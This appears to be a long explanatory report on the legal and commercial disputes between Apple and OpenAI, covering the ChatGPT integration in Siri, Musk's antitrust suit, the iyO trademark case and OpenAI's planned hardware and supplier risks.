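OpenAI also had a legal reason to describe the integration as a failure. Musk's companies argue that it gave OpenAI an unfair advantage, and OpenAI can answer that it brought little benefit. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI pointed out that its market share was falling at the time, as Google, Anthropic and other competitors gained users. That argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI's share might have fallen further without the integration.

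Still, there are good reasons to believe the general claim. If OpenAI lowered its forecast a month after the launch, it did so long before Apple sued, and its internal records should show the change. OpenAI's complaints to journalists in May 2026 also fit what it later told the court, although it had an interest in criticizing Apple then too.

OpenAI blamed the weak results on ChatGPT being off by default and taking several steps to turn on. Another possible reason is that the integration worked only on the newest iPhones at launch, so most iPhone owners could not have used it. OpenAI also said that few people were using Apple Intelligence in the first place, TechRadar reports. If that was the main problem, a more prominent ChatGPT button might not have helped much.

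The app may have been another reason. According to Wccftech, OpenAI's data indicated that users strongly preferred the app to the integration, which makes sense because anyone who already had the app could get fuller answers there. This preference suggests that the integration's poor results did not necessarily mean that few people used ChatGPT on iPhones.

### OpenAI's complaints and Apple's side

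In May 2026, OpenAI was considering legal action over the partnership, and its lawyers were already working with an outside law firm, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026).

OpenAI's main complaint was that Apple had not made proper use of ChatGPT. Wccftech reports that OpenAI said the integration gave shortened answers that were worse than the app's. An OpenAI employee told The Information that the company had spent months trying to improve the relationship but Apple had made little effort. The employee said OpenAI would rather avoid legal action but would not rule it out unless Apple became more willing to cooperate.

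The threat may have been partly a negotiating tactic. Nusca cites a New York Times report that it could serve as a "bargaining chip" while Apple prepared to work with OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI preferred to avoid a lawsuit, which is consistent with this explanation.

In public, Apple has mostly defended its choice of partner. It told the court in the antitrust case that it had done nothing wrong by starting with OpenAI, and that its plan to work with other chatbots was widely known (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI*, 2025). Katz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that Apple has since resolved the claims against it, while the case against OpenAI continues.

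Apple can also defend some of the obstacles OpenAI complains about as privacy protections. Apple says it designed the extension to let users decide what they share, and an outside company should arguably not receive users' questions without their consent. That justifies leaving ChatGPT off by default and asking for permission, but it does not explain why the answers would be shorter than those in the ChatGPT app, if OpenAI is right that they are.

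OpenAI is disappointed, but to show that Apple broke the integration agreement, it would have to identify a promise that Apple did not keep, such as a certain level of promotion or a particular place in Siri. Neither company has made those terms public.

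## Could the lawsuit take ChatGPT off the iPhone?

The lawsuit is unlikely to take ChatGPT off the iPhone. Apple does not ask the court to end the ChatGPT integration, and neither company's reported claims depend on the contract behind it. Either company could still end the integration for business reasons, and Apple has already given ChatGPT a smaller role in its newest version of Siri. The ChatGPT app is more likely to stay than the integration, because Apple would risk legal and commercial trouble by removing the app.

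Elon Musk's companies are challenging the partnership itself in a separate antitrust case. In September 2026 they moved to drop their claims against Apple, but they are still suing OpenAI.

### What Apple left out of its lawsuit

In footnote 13 of its complaint, Apple acknowledges that it has a written agreement with OpenAI covering the ChatGPT integration. It says the agreement "is not at issue here" and that the alleged theft has "no connection to that agreement".

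A court normally decides only the disputes that the parties bring to it, and none of the 13 requests at the end of Apple's complaint mentions ChatGPT or Siri. The last is a standard request for any other relief the judge considers "just and proper", but a judge would have little reason to cancel, on that basis, a contract that Apple says is not in dispute. Even if a jury found that OpenAI had stolen every hardware secret on Apple's list, the integration agreement would stay in force until it expired or one of the companies ended it.

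Apple does not explain why it added the footnote. It may have wanted to stop OpenAI from using the agreement to delay the case, since commercial contracts often require disputes to go to arbitration or to a particular court. In July, Apple was also still defending the partnership against Musk's companies, so it had good reason not to criticize the partnership in another court.

The lawsuit and the integration may overlap slightly in one place. Apple's list of trade secrets includes "AI and machine learning integration data" developed for its hardware, and the October order forbids OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information. OpenAI's engineers presumably need some of that information to keep ChatGPT working in each new version of iOS. Apple supplies it by choice, so it could hardly accuse OpenAI of breaking the order by using it for the integration, even if a very literal reading of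 the order might seem to forbid this.

OpenAI's counterclaims do not put the agreement at issue either, because none of those reported concerns the integration.

If OpenAI sues over the integration, the case would probably go to a California state court, or to arbitration if the agreement requires it. Federal courts hear ordinary contract disputes mainly when the two sides come from different states, but both companies are headquartered in California. The ChatGPT dispute would then have a different judge and timetable from the hardware case.

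### How could the integration end?

| What could happen | Who decides | What an iPhone user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement expires | Either company, by not renewing it | ChatGPT disappears from Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground, probably with a new version of iOS |
| One company terminates it early | Whichever company has a contractual right to do so | The same, perhaps with less warning |
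| Apple makes ChatGPT less prominent | Apple, within the limits of the agreement | ChatGPT remains in the settings, but Siri offers it less often or not at all |
| OpenAI withdraws | OpenAI, if the agreement allows it | ChatGPT disappears from Apple's features but remains available as an app |
| A settlement covers both hardware and ChatGPT | Both companies | Anything from no change to a larger role for ChatGPT or none |

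**Expiry.** The agreement's end date is not public, and there is no public evidence that either company has decided against renewing it. Apple kept ChatGPT in iOS 27, which it released after suing OpenAI. It could easily have removed ChatGPT in that release if it had wanted to and the agreement had allowed it.

Apple has ended a partnership this way before. In 2012 it removed Google's maps and the built-in YouTube app from the iPhone with iOS 6. Apple said its license for the YouTube app had ended. People lost the built-in versions when they updated their phones, but within months Google had released both as ordinary apps. Ending the ChatGPT integration would probably be less disruptive, because the ChatGPT app already exists.

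Users who had signed in to ChatGPT would also keep the conversations saved in their accounts, while those without an account would have no saved history.

Commercial contracts commonly let one side end the contract early if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Some also let either side leave without giving a reason. Nobody outside Apple and OpenAI knows whether their integration agreement has such clauses.

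As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has come closer to using one. In May it was considering sending a notice of breach, but there is no report that it did. Such a notice would not necessarily lead to termination. OpenAI objected that Apple promoted ChatGPT too little, so it might prefer money or better promotion to losing its place in Siri.

Apple told the court in a footnote that the alleged theft has no connection to the agreement. Ending the agreement over the alleged theft would therefore be awkward, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely quote the footnote. Apple could still do so if the agreement lets it leave without a reason, or if it contains a broad promise to respect Apple's intellectual property.

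**Less prominence** for ChatGPT is the best supported of the five possibilities, because it has already begun. Unlike the older Siri, Siri AI apparently does not suggest ChatGPT on its own. Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026, before it sued, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the change.

Apple's freedom to go further depends on the agreement. If Apple promised ChatGPT a particular place in Siri, it could not bury ChatGPT in a menu. Under California law, every contract also includes an unwritten duty not to deprive the other side of the contract's benefits. But courts do not use this duty to add promises the parties never made, so it would not help OpenAI much if the agreement let Apple decide how to promote ChatGPT.

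**Withdrawal by OpenAI.** OpenAI has not announced any plan to withdraw. The computing costs and the disappointing number of new subscribers are reasons to leave, but leaving would give up a place on hundreds of millions of devices and make more room for Claude or Gemini. Staying also costs OpenAI relatively little if few people use ChatGPT through Siri.

A settlement can cover business that was not part of the lawsuit. In April 2019, Apple and Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, settled a group of lawsuits over patents and royalties. Apple paid Qualcomm, and the two companies signed a six-year patent license and agreed that Qualcomm would supply chips to Apple.

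A settlement between Apple and OpenAI could also give ChatGPT a better place in Siri, or let both companies leave the integration agreement early. Apple might find better placement easier to concede than money. The public record shows no sign of such a deal yet. The companies may find it easier to settle only the hardware dispute, as Apple and Rivos did.

### Could Apple remove the ChatGPT app?

The ChatGPT app does not depend on the integration agreement. OpenAI distributes it under Apple's standard developer agreement. Under that agreement, Apple can remove an app that breaks its rules, and either side can end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice.

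Apple has used these powers against a company it was fighting in court. In August 2020 it removed the game *Fortnite* after the developer, Epic Games, broke the rules by adding its own payment system. Epic sued the same day. A federal judge refused to make Apple restore the game but stopped it from cutting off Epic's Unreal Engine, a set of tools that many other developers relied on. People who already had *Fortnite* could keep playing the old version but could not get updates. The game returned to the US App Store in May 2025.

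Apple would have a weaker case for removing ChatGPT than it had against Epic, because Epic deliberately broke a rule and nobody has reported that OpenAI did. Without a violation, the removal would look like retaliation for the hardware dispute.

Removing ChatGPT from the iPhone would be risky for Apple. The US Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that it keeps an illegal smartphone monopoly partly by restricting apps that would make people less dependent on the iPhone. Doing so would give the government a new example of Apple restricting a rival's app. It would also help OpenAI, which already accuses Apple of unfair competition in its counterclaims. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give app developers fair and non-discriminatory access to the App Store, and to allow other app stores on the iPhone.

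Apple would also lose its commission on ChatGPT subscriptions, and many iPhone owners would be angry to lose an app they use every day. ChatGPT was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025, according to Apple's ranking. iPhone owners could still use ChatGPT through OpenAI's website, so removing the app would not really cut them off.

There is no public sign that Apple has threatened to remove the ChatGPT app. Even if the integration ended, iPhone owners who use only the app would probably notice no change.

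### Musk's antitrust case

The antitrust case challenges the partnership more directly than Apple's lawsuit does. Musk's social media company X Corp. and his AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on August 25, 2025. SpaceXAI makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT.

X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) calls Apple and OpenAI "two monopolists joining forces" and says they have "locked up markets" for smartphones and AI chatbots. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), the companies alleged that Apple broke the law by integrating ChatGPT exclusively into Apple Intelligence.

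The theory depends on ChatGPT's advantage from being built into the phone. If Siri can pass questions only to ChatGPT, ChatGPT gains users and requests that its rivals cannot get in the same way. OpenAI can use these to improve its product, which makes it harder for Grok and others to catch up. Musk's companies also argue that the arrangement benefits Apple, because stronger competition among chatbots could eventually make people care less about which phone they own.

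Apple dismissed the alleged harm as "speculation on top of speculation", according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Calls Out Apple & OpenAI, Orders Lawsuit to Stay in Texas*.

The theory has obvious weaknesses. iPhone owners can download Grok from the App Store, and Apple says its agreement with OpenAI is not exclusive. OpenAI also promises not to train on requests from people who have not signed in, which limits how much those requests can help it. But a partnership can be exclusive in practice even if the contract allows others. Two years after Apple announced the integration, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot available through Siri.

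In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the xAI competition suit against Apple and OpenAI. He said his order was not a judgment on the merits, Scarcella of Reuters reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that Pittman did not explain his decision and that Musk's companies wanted billions of dollars in damages.

When Apple sued OpenAI in California on July 10, 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, the two companies were co-defendants in Texas, where both argued that their partnership was lawful. On September 14, X and SpaceXAI asked the Texas court to dismiss their claims against Apple, leaving OpenAI to defend the partnership without Apple.

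Their filing gave no reasons, but a confidential settlement soon came to light. OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms. It argued that the terms might undermine the claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

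OpenAI also had reason to wonder whether Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri as part of the deal, which would give ChatGPT a new competitor there. Neither company has published the terms, so this is only a possibility.

Pittman had scheduled the case for a four-week trial period beginning October 19, 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). Press reports do not make clear whether the trial began then.

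### What could the antitrust case change?

If OpenAI wins, the integration can continue as before. If it loses, the remedies could include damages or changes to how companies run such partnerships, according to Hoodline (2025). Federal antitrust law triples a winning plaintiff's damages, so a large verdict could be expensive for OpenAI without affecting ChatGPT on the iPhone.

The court could also order OpenAI not to seek or enforce exclusive terms with Apple. Apple says there are none, so this might change little. An order ending the integration would make little sense as a way to promote competition, because it would leave iPhone users with fewer chatbots to choose from. Opening Siri to Grok and other chatbots would be a more natural remedy, but the judge would find it hard to order Apple to redesign Siri now that Apple is no longer a defendant.

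Even if OpenAI lost the case, ChatGPT would more likely share its place in Siri than be removed. Apple seems to be moving that way regardless of the lawsuit, since hidden code in iOS 27 would let Claude work as a Siri extension.

The case may have more effect on any future contract dispute between Apple and OpenAI. If OpenAI later sues Apple for failing to promote ChatGPT, Apple could quote what OpenAI told the Texas court about how few people used Apple Intelligence. OpenAI could reply that poor promotion also hurt the integration, but it would need to show how many subscribers it lost as a result.

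### Was the partnership already fading?

Some evidence suggests that the partnership can survive the lawsuit. The integration has its own contract, and both companies still benefit from it. Apple also took care to keep the agreement out of its complaint, which it would have had less reason to do if it wanted to end the partnership soon.

Large companies often keep doing business with each other while they fight in court. Apple sued Samsung in 2011 for copying the iPhone, when Samsung made the iPhone's processors. The lawsuit lasted until 2018, and Apple kept buying parts from Samsung throughout. But ChatGPT would be much easier for Apple to replace than Samsung's parts would have been, so the comparison is only partly reassuring for OpenAI.

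Lance Ulanoff, a journalist at TechRadar, was more pessimistic. Three days after Apple sued, he wrote in *Apple vs OpenAI lawsuit* (Ulanoff, 2026) that the accusations, if true, could "scuttle the partnership". That could happen without a court order, because Apple and OpenAI have to share plans for unreleased software to keep the integration working, and Apple may not want to share them with a company it accuses of stealing its secrets. Yet the integration was still running nearly five months after Apple sued.

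The other view is that the partnership was already fading for commercial reasons. Before the July 2026 lawsuit, OpenAI was disappointed with the results, Apple had chosen Gemini, and OpenAI had talked with lawyers about the integration.

Both views are reasonable, because a contract can stay in force after losing much of its commercial value. ChatGPT could remain in the iPhone's settings for years while fewer and fewer people use it there. If Apple removes the integration, many people will probably blame the lawsuit, but a Siri that no longer needs ChatGPT would explain the removal at least as well. Apple normally previews the next version of iOS each June, so its plans for ChatGPT may become clearer in June 2027, quite possibly before any trial.

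## What devices is OpenAI building, and when are they due?

OpenAI's first AI device, due in 2027, will probably be a small portable speaker with a camera and no screen. OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027. It had earlier aimed for 2026 but gave up that date five months before Apple sued. Press reports also describe a phone, glasses and other products, none of which OpenAI has confirmed.

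Only a few of these details come from OpenAI. Most descriptions of the speaker come from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg and The Information. Most information about the phone comes from one analyst and Chinese newspapers that cite people at suppliers.

| Device | What OpenAI has confirmed | What the press reports | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First device | An early prototype with no screen, meant for a desk | A portable speaker with a camera and moving parts | 2027 |
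| Phone | Nothing specific | A custom chip and a Foxconn company as assembler | Late 2027 or 2028, though an earlier report had production starting in the first half of 2027 |
| Glasses | Nothing specific | Early development | 2028 at the earliest |
| Smart lamp | Nothing specific | In development | None |
| Earbuds | Only that the first device is not worn in the ear | A project with the code name "Sweetpea" | None |

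### What OpenAI has said

In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company was working on a "family of devices", according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026). Brockman said they were "coming soon" but gave no date and did not describe them.

In a February 2026 filing in its trademark dispute with iyO, OpenAI described an early prototype as a device without a screen that would sit on a desk and work alongside a phone and a laptop, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. 雷科技's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026) reports that Tang Tan had told the court in 2025 that the first prototype was neither an in-ear device nor a wearable.

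These statements deserve more trust than press leaks, because a company that misleads a court risks penalties. But they describe prototypes, and the final product could be different.

OpenAI has been advertising for people to work on operating systems, cameras and manufacturing for "a new generation" of AI consumer devices, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场 富士康旗下富智康获整机组装订单* (2026).

OpenAI has already sold one piece of hardware, a $230 miniature keyboard called the Codex Micro. It developed the keyboard with a specialist company, Work Louder, for people who use its coding tool, Codex. Nam's *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention* (2026) describes 13 switches, a Talk button and lights that show whether the AI is reasoning or carrying out a task. The keyboard is a computer accessory, far simpler than the devices OpenAI bought io to build.

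### The first device

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a speaker with a camera that would learn about its users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Bloomberg added in July that the device had a battery and parts that move on their own, as Constantin wrote in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). In August it described a doughnut shape about the size of a hockey puck and a price above $300, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*

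These accounts are consistent with each other and with the desk prototype in OpenAI's court filing. The price is less certain, because *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026) gave a range of $200 to $300 only about a week earlier.

The device would answer questions through ChatGPT, control home appliances and learn its owner's habits, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*. 雷科技 also lists microphones and environmental sensors, and says the lights and moving parts would make its responses livelier. With a camera, the device could see part of what its owner is talking about, so someone repairing a bicycle might ask which way to turn a bolt without describing the bicycle.

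张 argues that the camera is the main difference from older smart speakers, which could only listen for commands. Most people ended up using those for alarms and weather forecasts. A speaker that can see the room could offer help before anyone asks, but its owner must accept a machine that turns by itself and watches the home, and some people will surely refuse.

### The phone and other products

Reports of an OpenAI phone began in April 2026, when Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, said the company was developing phone processors with MediaTek and Qualcomm. He expected mass production in 2028. By late July, the reported plan was a customized MediaTek chip, with mass production in the first half of 2027.

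In November, the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that a Foxconn subsidiary had won the order to assemble the phone. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the phone could launch in late 2027 or 2028 and that its operating system is unknown. Several reports from suppliers make it fairly likely that a phone project exists, but OpenAI may not sell a phone, since companies often cancel products in development.

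At a meeting with about 50 Samsung executives in late October, Sam Altman also described "the next version of the smartphone" as a true AI companion and said he would like to build one with Samsung, according to Matei's *Sam Altman shared his vision of 'the next version of the smartphone'* (2026). No agreement has been reported, and it is unclear whether Altman meant the phone that Kuo described.

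There is less evidence for the other products. MacRumors reported in February that OpenAI was developing a smart lamp and considering glasses. Rumors of a pen, a pin and a recording device are little more than speculation. The October discovery order in Apple's case mentions a robotics team in OpenAI's hardware group, so robots are also possible, though a company can research robotics for years without selling a robot.

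### Why does OpenAI want its own device?

Altman told the court in the iyO case that he and Ive wanted "new ways for people to input their requests" and receive useful answers, Fortune (2025) reports. Richard Ho, a hardware executive at OpenAI, has argued that phones do not suit AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People open a phone app, do one thing and close it, but an agent may need to keep working in the background.

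Outsiders emphasize the data a device could collect. Tony Fadell, who created the iPod at Apple, says a device of its own would let OpenAI collect information it cannot get through smartphones (РБК, *Создатель iPod объяснил, зачем OpenAI собственное устройство*, 2026). Kuo makes a similar case for a phone, which can track where its owner is, what they are doing and whom they are talking to. He argues that OpenAI needs to control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent.

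This seems right for the iPhone. Apple decides what an app may do in the background, and the ChatGPT app generally cannot keep the camera running while the user is in another app. OpenAI also depends on Apple to include ChatGPT in Siri.

The speaker would only partly reduce this dependence. OpenAI's filing describes a device that people use alongside a phone, so many owners would probably still set it up or control it from an iPhone. A phone of its own would make OpenAI much more independent, but it would be much harder to make and sell.

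### The iyO trademark case

iyO sells a voice-controlled "audio computer" for the ears, which costs $999 and requires a custom fitting. On June 9, 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its purchase of io, iyO sued io, OpenAI, Altman and Ive for trademark infringement. "iyO" and "io" sound the same when spoken. iyO also said it had discussed its technology with the defendants in 2022, according to the Daily Journal.

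Altman called the lawsuit "silly, disappointing and wrong". He said he and Ive chose the name "io" in 2023 because it stands for "input/output", the way a computer receives and sends information.

On June 20, 2025, Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order barring the defendants from using "io" to market or sell products like iyO's. Such orders normally last 14 days, but this one stayed in force for ten months. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025), finding it likely that people would mistake iyO for the better-known io. The court also stressed that the order was narrow and did not cover unrelated products.

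In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had decided not to use the name "io" for any AI hardware. OpenAI asked Thompson to postpone the next hearing until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). iyO objected that nothing would stop OpenAI from changing its mind.

Thompson agreed with iyO and granted a preliminary injunction on April 23 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names on computer hardware. When iyO asked about Weynorth, the defendants objected and did not say whether they were connected to it. Thompson concluded that they might use the name again.

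The injunction does not stop OpenAI from developing or selling a device under a different name, and OpenAI told the court it had adopted one. The case continues, and a planning conference is scheduled for December 17, 2026. iyO has also added Tan as a defendant, so he is now in litigation with both iyO and Apple in the same federal district.

### How has the schedule changed?

| Date | What OpenAI or the press indicated | Before or after Apple sued? |
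|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's announcement video pointed to a product in 2026 | Before |
| November 2025 | Altman and Ive said they had their first prototypes, and Ive expected a product within two years | Before |
| February 2026 | OpenAI told the court it would not ship before the end of February 2027 | Before |
| July and August 2026 | The press reported a launch in early 2027, then simply in 2027 | After |
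| November 2026 | The press still expected the first device in 2027 | After |

The one clear delay, from 2026 to 2027, came before Apple sued on July 10, 2026, so the suit cannot have caused it. OpenAI originally aimed to ship by the end of 2026, according to MacRumors (2026), but the February filing pushed that back by at least two months. Ive's estimate in November 2025 had already allowed for a launch as late as the autumn of 2027.

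The iyO case is not an obvious cause either. OpenAI said it dropped the name after reviewing its product names, and rebranding should take much less time than developing a device.

OpenAI might still have unveiled the device in 2026 and sold it later. TechRepublic reports that the company had planned to unveil it in the second half of the year, and journalists still expected this in July. By early December there was no sign that OpenAI had done so, which could mean a further delay or just a decision to present the device closer to its launch.

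The earliest date OpenAI has given is the end of February 2027, but it has not promised to ship then. Only unnamed sources have said "early 2027". The changes in the phone's reported dates are even weaker evidence of a delay, because the dates come from different people with different access to the project.

### From prototype to mass production

A consumer device normally goes through five stages, which can overlap:

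1. **Design.** Designers and engineers choose the shape and the main parts. Ive's firm, LoveFrom, and OpenAI's hardware team share this work.
2. **Prototypes.** Engineers build a few working examples, often partly by hand, to find out whether the idea works.
3. **Supplier qualification.** The company tests sample parts and inspects factories to make sure that each supplier can meet its standards in large numbers and at an acceptable price.
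4. **Trial builds.** A factory makes small batches, first to check that the parts work together, then to test durability with the final materials, and finally to try out the assembly line at normal speed.
5. **Volume assembly.** The factory increases production until there are enough devices for a launch.

"Prototype" can mean very different things. The trademark courts accepted that io had a working prototype by June 2025, but Altman and Ive were still talking about "first prototypes" five months later. They may have meant a later, more complete version.

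Changes also become more expensive at each stage. Moving a button on a drawing costs almost nothing, but once the factory has cut steel molds for the case, the same change can require new molds and another round of tests. A speaker with moving parts needs extra testing because motors and joints wear out.

In February 2026, OpenAI had no packaging or marketing materials for the device, which suggests the launch was still far off. To ship in early 2027, the device would probably need to be in its last trial builds or in production by December 2026. OpenAI has not said which stage the device has reached.

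The reported suppliers belong mostly to the later stages:

- **Luxshare**, a Chinese manufacturer, would handle trial builds and volume assembly of the first device, if 雷科技 is right that it is the main manufacturer. In August, its chief operating officer told investors that a custom product for an overseas AI model company would contribute to its results in 2027. He did not name OpenAI. Luxshare also assembles AirPods and some iPhones for Apple.
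- **Foxconn** would assemble the phone through its subsidiary FIH. Kuo had originally named Luxshare as the phone's manufacturer, but Luxshare reportedly did not take on the assembly, possibly because it needed its resources elsewhere. Foxconn is the main assembler of the iPhone.
- **Goertek** has a less certain role. Apple's complaint names it as an OpenAI supplier, and it makes audio components as well as finished devices, so it could supply speaker parts or do assembly. It also works for Apple.

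张 reports that the camera company Sunny Optical has won orders to supply parts, probably camera modules, for two OpenAI devices. MediaTek would design the phone's processor, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that also manufactures Apple's processors, would make it.

凤凰网科技 cautions that the list of phone suppliers is not final until the companies confirm it. The overlap with Apple's suppliers is unsurprising, because few manufacturers can make small, complicated devices by the million, and most of those have worked for Apple. The unnamed metal-finishing company in Apple's complaint would be a parts supplier, which a device maker has to qualify before the trial builds. It is not publicly known which OpenAI device, if any, the company's metal parts were for.

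## How could the lawsuit delay or change OpenAI's devices?

The lawsuit will probably take up OpenAI's time and money, but it is unlikely to keep the company from selling devices. The most serious danger is a court order forcing OpenAI to redesign an important part late in development, though there is no public sign of one yet. If OpenAI's counterclaims are accurate, some suppliers are already avoiding work for OpenAI because they fear losing Apple's business.

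The trial is due to start on July 19, 2027, Inquisitr reports. The earliest shipping date OpenAI has given for its first device is almost five months before that, so the device may be on sale before a jury decides whether it contains Apple's trade secrets.

| Possible effect | Evidence that it has begun | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has to redesign a part | None in public | Apple must show that the part depends on one of its secrets |
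| Suppliers turn down OpenAI's work | OpenAI's allegations about unnamed suppliers | Large manufacturers still seem willing to work for OpenAI |
| Staff lose time, and engineers hesitate to join | Apple's letters to former employees and court-ordered testimony | California law protects people who change jobs |
| Apple's lawyers see unreleased plans | Court-ordered exchange of evidence | Protective orders restrict who sees them |
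| OpenAI pays damages and legal costs, and investors worry | Lawyers' bills, and press comment on the planned share sale | OpenAI's size |

### Redesigning a part

A court order barring OpenAI from using certain information would affect a device if engineers relied on that information to design a part, or if a factory needs it to make one. OpenAI would then have to find another way to make the part and test it again.

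In August 2026, Apple requested an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing products "based on Apple's technology", according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Tsai's *OpenAI Open Letter Responds to Apple Lawsuit* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) described the request more narrowly, as a bar on accessing, using or disclosing Apple's information. The October order is similarly narrow, so OpenAI can keep developing devices.

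OpenAI has not reported changing any design because of the order, but the order could still affect the work in ways outsiders wouldn't notice. For example, an engineer who used to work at Apple may be unsure whether a battery test is an Apple secret or common practice, and may choose a slower test to be safe.

OpenAI's best protection is records showing that it developed its parts independently, such as dated drawings, test results, rejected samples and emails with suppliers. These would be most convincing if they showed engineers trying several approaches before choosing one. Records showing a finished design that appeared a week after a new hire arrived from Apple would look much worse.

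If Apple challenged a particular part, OpenAI could assign the redesign to engineers who had never worked at Apple or seen the disputed files. This "clean-room" process may be harder for OpenAI than for most companies because so many of its hardware engineers came from Apple.

A court can also delay a product to cancel out an unfair head start. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month ban on McCain's use of a spiral potato-cutting blade because McCain had saved time by using Lamb-Weston's trade secrets. A similar ban could hurt OpenAI even if it could develop the disputed part on its own.

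Apple could also go to the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets. In February 2021 the commission banned imports of many electric-car batteries from the South Korean company SK Innovation for ten years, after finding that SK had destroyed evidence in a case brought by its rival LG. SK settled two months later for about $1.8 billion. Most of OpenAI's reported manufacturers are Asian, so an import ban could keep a device out of the US, its most important market. But nobody has reported that Apple has asked for a ban, and these investigations usually take well over a year.

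### An example: the disputed finish

Apple alleges that OpenAI had a partner use Apple's secret metal-finishing process. It is not known whether any planned OpenAI device uses the finish, so the following example is hypothetical and its durations are assumptions.

Suppose a company is about to launch a speaker with a metal housing. It has finished the design, approved its suppliers and completed two of its three trial builds, which tested the fit and durability of the parts. It still has to spend four weeks testing the assembly line and eight weeks building up stock. A rival then claims that the housing's finish is one of its own trade secrets.

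| Remaining work (assumed weeks) | No order | Order covers the finish | Order covers all metal housing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Prototypes | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Supplier qualification | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Trial builds | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Volume assembly before launch | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **12** | **25** | **44** |
| **Delay** | **None** | **13** | **32** |

**With no order**, the company launches in 12 weeks. It might still choose to prepare another finish in case it loses later.

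**If the order covers only the finish**, the housing can keep its shape. The company picks another finish, makes samples and approves a supplier to apply it. It then repeats the durability build, because a new coating may scratch or wear differently, and runs the assembly-line test. The launch is about three months late. If the company had already approved a second finish, it would only need to repeat the durability build, which would delay the launch by four weeks.

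**If the order covers all metal housing parts**, the company would have to design a new housing, perhaps in plastic. This could affect cooling as well as appearance, since metal carries heat away from the electronics and plastic generally does not. The company would need new molds and have to repeat all three trial builds. The launch would be more than seven months late and could miss a holiday season.

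The timing of the order matters as much as its scope. If the order against the finish came while the company was still sketching the housing, the company might lose only a week or two. If the order came after launch and the company had to stop sales at once, developing and testing a new finish would take 17 weeks on the same assumptions. A judge might instead let the company sell its existing stock or pay a royalty.

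A narrow order against OpenAI is much more plausible than one covering a whole category of parts, because Judge Davila has already objected to one of Apple's definitions as too vague. Apple would need strong evidence to get the broader order.

### Suppliers that depend on Apple

A supplier may turn OpenAI down even if Apple never raises the subject. Apple buys parts for hundreds of millions of devices every year, while the only hardware OpenAI has sold so far is a keyboard. For a supplier that gets much of its income from Apple, a small order from OpenAI may not be worth the risk of upsetting Apple.

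Goertek, which Apple names as one of OpenAI's suppliers, has lost work from a big customer before. In November 2022 it said that a major overseas customer had told it to suspend production of one audio product, which press reports identified as a type of AirPods. Goertek estimated that it would lose up to 3.3 billion yuan (about $460 million) in revenue that year.

The lawsuit gives suppliers another reason to be careful. A company that works for both Apple and OpenAI could have to hand over documents or send its managers to testify. It might also worry that Apple will accuse it of sharing a secret process. Some suppliers will probably ask OpenAI to promise in writing that its designs are its own and that it will pay their legal costs if Apple sues them.

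The only direct evidence that suppliers are pulling back comes from OpenAI's counterclaims. The company says one supplier moved OpenAI's work to a night shift and another dropped planned work because of Apple's threats. These changes would add costs whether or not Apple broke the law, because a night shift usually means higher wages and a company that loses a supplier has to qualify a new one.

Foxconn's reported phone order and Luxshare's forecast for 2027 both came after Apple sued, so the lawsuit does not seem to have deterred the largest manufacturers. OpenAI may have more trouble with small specialists, because only a few companies may be able to produce a particular finish or hinge.

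OpenAI could turn to companies that mainly supply Samsung or other device makers and have less to fear from Apple. Using these suppliers may lead to higher prices or more testing, but OpenAI can afford to pay for factory equipment in advance, which would make its orders less risky for them.

### Apple's letters and the effect on staff

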